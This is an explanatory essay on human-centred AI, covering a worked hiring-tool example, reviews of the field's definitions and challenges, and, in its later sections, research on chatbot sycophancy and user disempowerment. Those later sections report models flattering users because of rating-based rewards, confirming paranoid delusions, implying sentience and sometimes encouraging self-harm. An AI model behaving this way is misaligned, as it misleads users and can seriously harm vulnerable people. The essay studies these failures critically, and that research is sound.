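In an invented case, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 300 of them from qualified people. Recruiters spend six minutes on each application and wrongly reject 5% of the qualified applicants, or 15 people. After the employer introduces a screening tool, recruiters spend only two minutes on each application but wrongly reject 9%, or 27 people. The tool saves recruiters about 67 hours, but 12 more qualified people lose their chance of an interview.

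A user-centred team would time the recruiters, ask them how they liked the tool and check whether they reached their goals. Review time has fallen from 100 hours to 33, so efficiency has tripled. Effectiveness has hardly changed, with the number of qualified people who get through the screening falling about 4%, from 285 to 273. A recruiter with ten interviews to fill would not notice the difference, and she would never meet the 12 qualified people who no longer get through. The team would reasonably conclude from these measures that the tool is a success.

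A team that also studied affected persons would calculate the risk to a qualified applicant, which has risen by 80%, from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 11. The team could learn this only if someone reread the rejected applications, which is extra work that no recruiter has asked for.

At Landay's community level, the team would also want to know who the 27 people are. Suppose that 60 of the qualified applicants are over 50, and that recruiters used to wrongly reject 5% of both this group (3 people) and the other 240 (12 people). With the tool, they wrongly reject 13 of the older applicants and 14 of the younger ones. The total is still 27 and the average 9%, but the rate is now 22% for older applicants and 6% for everyone else. An evaluation that reported only the average would not show that 10 of the 12 additional wrongful rejections were of older applicants.

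The tool's effect on society depends on how many employers use it. Suppose that the 300 qualified people apply to three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 9% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, probably none of the 300 will be wrongly rejected by all three. If all three employers use the same tool and make the same mistakes because of it, 27 people will be, although each employer's own figures would look the same in both cases.

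The other accounts would raise concerns that these figures don't measure. Riedl would want the tool to explain a rejection in terms the applicant could use. Wang and colleagues would send someone to watch what happens to the saved time, since managers might give each recruiter three times as many applications. Sigfrids and colleagues would have citizens and applicants help decide whether such screening is acceptable, and under what rules.

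The tool may still be justified on the wider view, since 67 hours of people's working lives are worth something and there is no agreed way to weigh them against 12 lost interviews. But the wider view also gives the employer a reason to consider other designs, which a team measuring only the recruiters' time and satisfaction would not have. For example, recruiters could spend the missing four minutes on every application they were about to reject. Even if those included all 700 unqualified applicants and the 27 qualified ones, this would take about 48 hours and still leave 18 hours saved. If the longer review were as accurate as the old one, wrongful rejections would fall back to about 15. The recruiters would have to do it without seeing the tool's rating, because participants in the résumé experiment tended to follow the AI's preferences.

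### The case for stopping at the user

There is still good reason to prefer the narrower scope, because a developer can measure how long a task takes, how many errors users make and whether they are satisfied, and can check whether the next version is better. Much of the literature uses "human-centric" without any such measures. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reviews more than 70 papers that invoke human-centricity as a design principle and calls the concept "operationally vacuous", because practitioners cannot measure or evaluate it. It is harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to benefit humanity than a promise to cut review time to two minutes.

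Users can also speak for themselves, and experts who claim to know better may be wrong. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that institutions tend to treat users' attachment to a chatbot as confusion about what it is, although by their own accounts these users were not confused. It adds that for some of them, the alternative to talking with an AI is silence rather than human company. A developer who overruled these users for the sake of "society" would need a better reason than the assumption that they were confused.

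Society also has no agreed representative, and someone who speaks for people in general may be speaking mainly for people like themselves. Landay's transport experts can predict congestion, but they have no special authority to decide how much congestion a shorter or more pleasant commute is worth. *Which Humans?* (2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, asks which people human-centred AI is supposed to be centred on, given how unequally communities have shared the benefits and harms so far.

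These arguments are strong against vague claims about society but much weaker as a reason to ignore affected persons. The 12 rejected applicants can be counted as easily as the 67 hours. Applicants can describe their experience as well as recruiters can, and researchers can survey them, as they did the passers-by in the plaza. The outer level is the hard part, because the effects are slow, the evidence is mostly forecasts and people disagree about what they want.

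*Human-centric AI* suggests that communities should state their own values, and offers two models. One is ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people. The other is "maximum feasible participation", a principle from American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s, under which poor residents were to help run the services meant for them. Both would reduce the need for someone to speak for the community, but when its members disagree, somebody would still have to make the decision and be accountable for it.

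### Objections to the word "human"

Some critics object to the word "human" itself. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) argues that AI is inevitably centred on humans. Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour. This definition covers even the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-uppers" whom some British workers paid to wake them.

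Guest sorts such relationships into three types. Replacement is neutral and leaves people's skills unchanged. Enhancement is beneficial and gives people new skills, as when they learn mental arithmetic with an abacus. Displacement is harmful, because people lose skills or never acquire them, and it usually hides the labour of others. A calculator can displace the skill of addition for a child who has not yet learned to add, while an adult who uses the same calculator loses little or nothing.

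Hidden labour is central to Guest's argument. Guest compares today's chatbots to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing "automaton" operated by a man hidden in its cabinet. A chatbot relies on the people whose writing its developers used as training data, the programmers, and low-paid workers who refine its output. Guest considers talk of putting humans at the centre of AI misleading because they have always been part of it.

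But a system can depend on people without serving them. One of Guest's own examples of displacement is the garment factory, which could not run without its workers and may treat them very badly. Calling AI human-centred in the wider sense is a claim about whose interests guided its design, and that claim can be false. Guest's distinction between harmful and beneficial relationships relies on the same kind of judgement. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the term, but it does identify people whom designers easily overlook. Data workers are affected by a chatbot, but no usability test of the finished product would include them.

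Guest is less convincing on current AI. The paper always classifies language models used for essays, image generators and chatbots used for companionship as displacement. The calculator example suggests that the classification should depend on the person using the tool. A student who has never learned to write an essay stands to lose more than a journalist with twenty years' practice. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear, as Guest describes an adult's use of a calculator as enhancement in one passage and as replacement in another.

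Guest finds four themes in the literature on human-centred AI: supporting human skills without displacing them, building human values into systems, using human performance as a benchmark, and studying AI with the methods of psychology. The last two have little to do with whom AI serves, since software could equal people on every test and still treat applicants unfairly. Guest wants researchers to stop treating benchmarks as meaningful. That is reasonable for benchmarks meant to prove that a machine thinks like a person, but it would be a mistake to extend it to measures such as the wrongful rejection rate. Without that measure, the employer in the invented example would never learn about the 12 people.

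*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) examines what prominent texts in the field take a human to be. It identifies five characteristics, defined here in their usual philosophical senses: universalism (treating people as essentially the same everywhere), individualism (treating each person as separate from others), instrumentalism (valuing things as means to an end), psychologism (explaining people by what goes on in their minds) and exceptionalism (setting humans apart from the rest of nature). The paper challenges this picture by drawing on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, for whom human existence is essentially political.

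Individualism is a fair charge against user-centred AI and, to a large extent, against Riedl's two capacities. It is less fair to Landay, and Sigfrids and colleagues already treat people as citizens who decide things together. Their approach also suggests what an Arendtian view would add to the hiring example. The calculations there all concern what happens to applicants, and none would show an employer whether applicants and workers had any say, perhaps through a union or a parliament, in the use of screening software.

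Developers can partly answer the charge of universalism by specifying which people they mean, as with the separate figures for older and younger applicants. Instrumentalism and psychologism are harder to avoid because so much evaluation measures how a system affects a person's performance or state of mind. Landay's buildings, with their measurements of stress and belonging, are open to both charges. *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI* (2024), which draws on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, likewise calls for a broader view of the human that includes vulnerability.

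Human exceptionalism is the hardest charge for defenders of human-centred AI to rebut, because the name itself puts humans first. They can reply that damage to nature counts because it usually harms people too. Sigfrids and colleagues do not think this is enough. They want human-centricity to include the natural environment and other living beings, and suggest that "planet-centricity" might be a better word.

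## Which challenges do reviews of human-centred AI identify?

Researchers who disagree about what human-centred AI is may still agree about the challenges it faces. Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues (2023) name six in *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*: human well-being, responsible design, privacy, a framework for design and evaluation, governance with independent oversight, and interaction that respects people's cognitive capacities.

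The list is the consensus of 26 experts from universities, industry and government in North America, Europe and Asia. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, started the project, and a conference series sponsored it, according to HCI International's *Open Access White Paper* (2023). The work took 20 months, according to the University of Central Florida, where Ozmen Garibay teaches. The organisers recruited volunteers through professional networks. In early 2021, the group gathered opinions through an online questionnaire and discussion, sorted them into areas and ranked them. That July, members met for a day and condensed the results to six challenges, which they then wrote up.

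The list came from 26 experts, not from a systematic review, in which researchers set out their search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat the work. It is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but another 26 experts might have chosen differently. The organisers also picked people for their expertise, not for their experience of being screened, scored or recorded by an AI system.

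### Human well-being

Ozmen Garibay and colleagues treat well-being as the overall purpose of human-centred AI. They distinguish feeling good, which includes happiness and satisfaction with life, from living well, which includes meaning and self-realisation. They suggest self-determination theory as a foundation, the psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. They want evaluations to cover groups as well as individuals, and long-term as well as immediate effects. They also want correcting a faulty system to be much cheaper and quicker.

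One concern in these reviews is that a tool can move risk or work from one person to another. In one case, a patient could not get adequate pain treatment because an algorithm suggested a high risk of overdose. The doctors were the tool's users, but they had little ability to check the rating and generally accepted it. The patient, who had the least power to correct the error, had to confront the company and discovered that prescriptions for the patient's dog had skewed the result.

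The paper's main case study is social media, where companies measure success by counting views, likes, comments and follows, and tune their recommendations to increase them. The paper proposes that people have a right to know where information comes from, whether they are talking to a bot and whether a campaign is targeting them. Two of its other principles are harder to reconcile, since platforms should not filter what people see but should promote curation moderated by experts and "legitimate institutions".

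### Responsible design

This challenge is about who answers for harm, whether people can understand an AI's decisions, and whether those decisions are fair. Responsibility is hard to assign when many companies contribute to a system that keeps learning after release. People who follow a system's recommendation may also feel less responsible for the outcome. Even if a court finds someone liable and awards compensation, the victim may feel that no appropriate person has taken the blame. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues want institutions to be as accountable for decisions made by their algorithms as for decisions made by people. Under that rule, an employer could not excuse a discriminatory shortlist by blaming the software.

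They also acknowledge that a company may adopt a "responsible AI" framework partly as marketing.

Developers have to choose a measure of fairness, and the choice affects who benefits. Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and the same must hold for unqualified people. In the invented hiring example, 47 of the 60 qualified applicants over 50 got through the screening (78%), compared with 226 of the 240 younger ones (94%), so the tool does not meet equalised odds. It could still achieve demographic parity by letting through enough unqualified older applicants to equalise the selection rates, but this would not help the 13 qualified older applicants it rejected.

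Developers can try to correct unfairness by changing the data before training, penalising unfair results during training, or changing the decision thresholds afterwards. None of these techniques determines which measure of fairness is right. The review describes the choice as between equalising the probability of benefit and minimising harm to the worst-off people.

### Privacy

AI systems that deal with people need data about people, including many who will never use the system. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues start from six ideas of privacy that the legal scholar Daniel Solove identified in 2002: being left alone, limiting others' access to oneself, keeping secrets, controlling information about oneself, protecting one's personality and dignity, and protecting intimate relationships.

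One example is an imaginary robot that helps someone live at home. It brings water on request, gives reminders about medication and raises the alarm after a fall. For this it needs a microphone, a camera, the ability to move around and a record of the person's medicines. Even if the occupant has agreed to all of this, visitors may not have agreed to any of it. The occupant may also stop noticing the robot, which could then record a conversation with a doctor. In practice, what happens to the recording is almost entirely up to the manufacturer.

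Consent at the start is therefore not enough, and the paper gives two further reasons. People say they care about privacy but give their data away for very little, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Organisations can also combine data sets to learn things that nobody disclosed, or use data for a new purpose, as police forces have done with ancestry DNA databases.

According to the paper, developers should ask whether the purpose of a system is acceptable before they ask what data it needs. They should then collect as little data as possible and protect it according to how sensitive it is. The hardest demand to meet is giving people control over their data. A company can delete a stored recording, but the paper does not settle how far one person's data affects a trained model or whether that person can effectively withdraw it.

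They endorse "privacy by design", seven principles that include making privacy the default setting and building it in from the beginning. The seventh is that a system should be "user-centric". Read literally, this leaves out the robot's visitors, much like the courier in Landay's lobby.

### Design and evaluation

The fourth challenge is to fit human-centred design into the way developers build AI. In ordinary machine learning, developers choose a numerical objective and train the system to maximise it. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues would treat that objective as one engineering requirement among others and put people's own objectives at the centre. They concentrate on systems of medium to high risk because they think very low-risk systems need no special measures and very high-risk systems should not be allowed.

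They use self-driving cars to explain why this requires people. Developers can test software that detects pedestrians on recorded video, because they know where the pedestrians are. But recordings don't show how sharply a car may accelerate before its passengers feel uncomfortable. That depends on the passengers, the traffic and how bumpy the ride is, so developers have to ask people riding in the car.

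Researchers can misdirect a whole field by relying on a poor measure. Early researchers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, measured satisfaction and changes in behaviour as well as accuracy. Most then settled on a single measure, the average error in predicting users' ratings, because they could calculate it from existing data without involving anyone. It weighted all errors equally, whether an item was at the top of the list or one that nobody would see. It also favoured systems that recommended more of what people already knew. Accuracy improved enormously, but the extremely accurate systems never proved practical, and researchers moved on to broader measures such as diversity.

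Another proposal is to give academics access to stable groups of people willing to try experimental systems. Such groups would help researchers study how people use a system over months or years. Google and Amazon regularly experiment on their users, while most university researchers have to rely on one-off studies of students or online workers. MovieLens, a film recommender that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, is a rare exception.

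### Governance and independent oversight

Ozmen Garibay and colleagues place forms of governance on a continuum from laws with serious penalties to personal moral decisions that may have no consequences, with professional standards and codes of practice in between. Laws usually come after the harm has occurred. For example, they trace Britain's online safety legislation to proposals in 2017 and thought it might not take effect until 2024. They therefore favour more flexible governance that tries to anticipate problems during development, though they still want enforcement.

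They offer five ground rules. Developers should account for the environmental impact of AI, including its carbon emissions. Independent bodies should certify products, perhaps with labels like those on food. Outsiders should be able to verify a company's claims through audit trails, because no company should "mark its own homework". Developers should involve people from many cultures and sectors, including those whom a product affects. Developers should also document whom they consulted, what trade-offs they made and whose concerns they did not accommodate.

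The documentation rule is modest but useful. It would show whether anyone had asked rejected applicants about the screening software and what the developer did with their answers, though it would not give those applicants a veto. The environmental rule widens the scope of human-centred AI almost as far as Norman's "all living things". According to the paper, neither American priorities on competition nor European ones on human rights give the planet enough weight.

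### Interaction and cognition

The sixth challenge is to design AI that works with people's mental abilities and limits. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues describe four levels of collaboration at work: people and AI may work separately or compete; they may complement each other; they may depend on each other's abilities; or they may collaborate so closely that the AI becomes an extension of the person's mind.

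Another scheme divides a task into making sense of the situation, deciding, being able to act and having the authority to act. If the AI does everything except authorise the action, the person approves decisions without understanding the reasons for them. If a person does all four, the main risks are overload and error. These risks make it hard to accept the University of Central Florida's summary of the challenge, that humans must keep "complete control".

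Collaboration with AI can also change the job. In a study of banks cited in the review, systems that took over decisions let less qualified employees do work they otherwise could not, but deskilled their well-qualified colleagues.

Some of the paper's assumptions have dated. In January 2023, it listed logical reasoning and language processing among the things people do better than AI, which is no longer a safe basis for dividing work. Its open research questions have dated less. They include whether an AI can be a true teammate and, if so, how people can remain the ultimate decision makers.

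### Competing definitions

Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, systematically reviewed what researchers mean by the term. In July 2022 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for "human-centred AI" and close variants. They found 215 records and kept 109 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. About two-thirds of the 109 did not define human-centred AI.

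Shneiderman's definition was the most widely used. He wants AI to improve human performance and to be reliable, safe and trustworthy. It should also strengthen people's belief in their own abilities, encourage creativity, clarify responsibilities and help people take part in social life. He rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for instance, can set the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

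Wei Xu, another of the 26 experts, defines human-centred AI by three components. Ethically aligned design avoids discrimination, maintains fairness and does not replace people. Human factors design makes AI understandable, useful and usable. The third component is technology that more fully reflects human intelligence. Its inclusion is surprising, because a machine could think more like a person without serving people any better.

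Schmager and colleagues combined the definitions into their own, in which developers use human-centred design to understand a system's purpose, the values at stake and the properties it should have. Developers try to augment people's abilities while keeping people in control, and to promote the well-being of individuals and society. They also consider whether the system is necessary, its context, the law and ethics.

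These definitions would start the design of hiring software in different places. Shneiderman's begins with performance, so a developer might look first at the recruiter. Xu's explicitly rules out discrimination, which makes the applicant relevant too. Schmager and colleagues include necessity, which allows for Gasson's question of whether to build the tool at all. But their definition gives no guidance on a tool that augments the recruiter but disadvantages applicants, and combining more definitions would not provide it.

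In a later review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025) sorted the elements of the field into purposes (augmentation, automation and AI autonomy), values (ethics, safety and performance) and properties (oversight, comprehension and integrity). Automation fits awkwardly among the purposes, since many of the definitions in their earlier review describe AI as enhancing people rather than replacing them.

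### What practitioners consider important

To find out which attributes matter most, Pyae collected 81 definitions from academic papers, company websites, videos and other sources. He kept 15 attributes that appeared in more than half of them and added 11 less common ones with the help of 15 experts. Then 120 AI professionals and other experts rated the importance of each attribute on a scale from 1 to 7.

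"Human values" had the highest average score (5.91), followed by "human benefits" (5.75), "user-centric data" (5.73) and "human trust" (5.72). Usability scored 5.48, human control 5.38 and well-being 5.34. Stakeholder engagement ranked 23rd out of 26 (5.07), and human emotions ranked last (4.82).

With 120 respondents, each average has a sampling error of about 0.1, so the order of the second, third and fourth attributes could easily be due to chance. Practitioners rated human values 0.84 higher than stakeholder engagement, which is much too large a gap to be due to chance. Yet talking to the people affected is one of the few ways to check whether a system has the right values.

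Pyae includes privacy under "user-centric data", alongside consent and relevance, rather than listing it separately. Pyae acknowledges that the survey underrepresented end users and policymakers. The results therefore describe the priorities of people in the profession, and what they say they value may differ from what they do.

### What the reviews can measure

Comparative studies are needed to show whether human-centred methods work better than others. In *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods*, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on human-centred AI in design. They retrieved 1,035 articles from three databases and kept 14, nearly half of them conference abstracts. Only eight of the 14 described a design method, and none allowed a comparison between techniques. Trustworthiness was the most common design principle, appearing in six studies,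 followed by explainability in four. They also found that the field's principles were often too vague to put into practice.

In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) extracted 330 principles from 35 papers about AI that explains its outputs to people, and grouped them under 43 codes. That is an average of nearly eight principles per code. Some codes may be broad, but they also observe that many researchers present their principles without comparing them with earlier ones. Reading more of this literature therefore won't necessarily give a developer new ideas.

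*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a 2026 overview of the field's foundations and approaches, concludes that most approaches deal with isolated activities such as explainability or usability, and that developers lack methods they can apply throughout the life of a system. *Two Integration Pathways in Human-Centered Requirements Engineering* (2026) covers a related field, the study of how software developers establish what people need. Evaluations in that field also focused on usability and satisfaction, so they captured users' immediate impressions more than long-term effects.

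These reviews also cover older research than their dates suggest. Bevilacqua and colleagues searched up to October 2023, and Hughes and colleagues included papers from before November 2023. Schmager and colleagues ran the search for their 2023 review before ChatGPT existed. None of them could have found much research on agents that work on their own for days.

A more basic limit is that reviews count publications rather than people harmed. Six of 14 studies adopted trustworthiness as a principle, which shows what interested researchers, not how often AI betrays people's trust. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and people's sense of self, warns that its findings are patterns in 15 selected conferences and journals, not estimates for all research. They are even less useful for estimating how many people AI has harmed. That would require counting both the people a system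 dealt with and those it treated wrongly. The story of the dog's prescriptions proves that such an error can happen, but not how often it does.

The reviews also cannot establish that human-centred methods reduce harm. That would require comparing similar projects that did and did not use them, and Gasson's study of the engineering company also lacked such a comparison. The methods may well work, but the 14 studies that Bevilacqua and colleagues found did not test them against each other.

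### How the lists match

*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) sorts 44 aspects of human-centred AI, drawn from 18 papers, into eight groups. The table matches the six challenges to these groups and to the other reviewers' categories. The matches are approximate because the reviewers divided the field in different ways.

| Challenge | Schmager and colleagues' 2025 review | Herrmann | Pyae | Bevilacqua and colleagues | Who must take part in testing |
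|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Augmentation, safety | Benefits and well-being, safety | Well-being, benefits, emotions | Safety, emotion | Users for stress and satisfaction; affected persons for harm to others |
| Responsible design | Ethics, comprehension | Fairness, transparency, accountability | Human values, dignity | Fairness, explainability, accountability | Users for explanations; affected persons for fairness; courts and regulators for liability |
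| Privacy | No separate category | Privacy | User-centric data | Privacy | Users for settings; affected persons for consent; organisations and regulators for what happens to data |
| Design and evaluation | Human-centred design methods | No separate category | Design principles, usability, user involvement | User needs, acceptability | Users alone for usability; affected persons and organisations for wider measures |
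| Governance and oversight | Oversight | Accountability | Stakeholder engagement | No close match | Organisations, regulators and affected persons |
| Interaction and cognition | Augmentation, automation, comprehension | Autonomy, variance | Control, decision-making, cognition | Decision-making authority | Users alone for understanding and workload; organisations for changes to jobs |

The agreement across the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists share sources and some ideas are therefore counted several times. Herrmann analysed the six challenges paper, and three of his four entries under privacy come from it. Shneiderman and Xu helped write that paper, and their definitions also feature prominently in the literature that Schmager and colleagues reviewed.

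Herrmann adds "variance", which means offering several outputs so that users can see that the AI's first answer is only one possibility. He notes that this may conflict with safety if safety means always giving the correct answer.

Developers can test most of the interaction challenge with users alone, for example by measuring in a laboratory whether recruiters understand an explanation or notice a mistake. But Herrmann argues that colleagues, as well as the software, should help to explain what an AI does. Laboratory results may therefore not show how well recruiters will manage at work, where some can ask a colleague how the tool was trained and others have nobody to ask when it changes. Herrmann also points out that Ozmen Garibay and colleagues value the sociotechnical perspective but do not refer to its basic principles, such as Mumford's.

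Governance is at the other extreme. Users can say whether a certification label is readable, but not whether the auditor saw the right records or whether a regulator would act on a bad result. Affected persons belong in almost every row, and Ozmen Garibay and colleagues endorse "not about us without us". Yet they divide their recommendations among researchers, developers, business leaders and policymakers, and give affected persons no role in carrying them out. They assign inclusiveness, avoiding bias, preventing side effects and accountability to all four groups, which risks the diffusion of responsibility they warn about elsewhere.

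## When does satisfying the user fail the person?

Job applicants and passers-by are easy to overlook because they do not use the product. But developers can also fail the users they study, by giving them what is pleasing in the moment instead of what they would want on reflection or what is good for them.

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother and asks a chatbot whether she was right. Her momentary preference, expressed by clicking or rating, may be for a "yes". Her considered preference, which is what she would want if she had the relevant facts and time to think, may be for an honest opinion. Her well-being is how well her life goes, including whether she and her brother make up. These three often coincide, but not always. Even on reflection, she might want comfort tonight and honesty tomorrow. If her brother is abusive, an apology she sincerely wants to make could be bad for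 her.

### How ratings can produce flattery

AI sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them more than the facts warrant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model's answers come to look better to the people judging them without improving.

An AI model can satisfy users while failing them, without anyone intending it. People like agreement, so they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. When developers train a model to earn higher ratings, it learns to agree more. Users then like the model when developers test it, so the results look like an improvement.

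OpenAI described one such case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

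Adding user ratings to a model's reward can favour flattery over candour, even if developers still reward quality. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.55 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.75. If ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.775 to 0.705. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. The two answers tie when ratings make up a third of the total, and the flattering one scores higher above that.

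OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The account does show that OpenAI made the wrong decision by relying on whether users liked the model.

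Training on people's preferences doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, for instance by giving a moral verdict that the user should reach herself. A version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, wrote 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers the preference model scored highest neither substantially increased nor reduced the share that took over the user's judgement. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not make the problem worse.

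### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

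The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts. For general requests for advice, they counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which left a median of 885 answers per model out of 3,027. They tested the models in 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, participants discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the difference between those who received endorsement and those who received criticism.

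| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again. Neither a warm tone nor the label changed the effect on their judgement, so telling users that a machine wrote the reply would probably not protect them. One possible reason for the effect is that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

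The main weakness is that the study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap could therefore come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more apologetic, or both. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

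Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Both results can be right, because blame and willingness to apologise are different things. But the comparison suggests that criticism accounts for some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

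It is also unclear how often making amends would have been right. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged the participant to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real disputes.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied what happens when people repeatedly talk to a flattering chatbot. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

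After each session, people with the flattering chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with other people as before, but felt only 0.13 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points for those with the neutral chatbot. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

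A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. But the chatbots in the experiment kept no memory between conversations. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, so a commercial chatbot with memory might have a larger effect.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot goes beyond preferring its advice, because the person struggles to cope without it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations of this kind among Claude's users. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching their message limit, or dismissed therapy and family as useless. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Transcripts can't show whether the chatbot had displaced that support or the user had turned to the chatbot because the support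 was already gone. Taking the chatbot away would help in the first case but might do harm in the second.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Those conversations came from a larger study in which Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering to the extent that it leads people to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. By this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to understand, judge or act.

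The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude answered elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development. If the same 0.076% rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

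In some transcripts, harm had probably already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote for them, then immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

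The researchers then looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only when users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on judgements that were not their own, and the signs of this often included regret. This is the most direct evidence here that ratings fail because people mark down only the harm they notice.

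Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and one of the company's models classified the conversations. Its classifications were within one severity level of human judges' more than 95% of the time, which is good enough for a rough picture but not for precise rates. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, in the users, or in what users were willing to confide.

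### What 19 people's transcripts can show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, according to the users or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

In a delusional spiral, a user puts forward a grandiose or paranoid idea, the chatbot affirms and embellishes it, and the user builds on the reply. About half of the users studied developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21% claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. One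 of the users died by suicide. The paper gives two conflicting rates for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17% and a third.

These logs prove that such spirals happen and show in detail how they unfold. They cannot show how common the spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs with no sign of delusion. They also cannot show that sycophancy was the cause, because without logs from similar users who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether 70% is unusually high. The researchers caution that many of the behaviours they counted also occur in ordinary conversations. They also used an AI to label the messages, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

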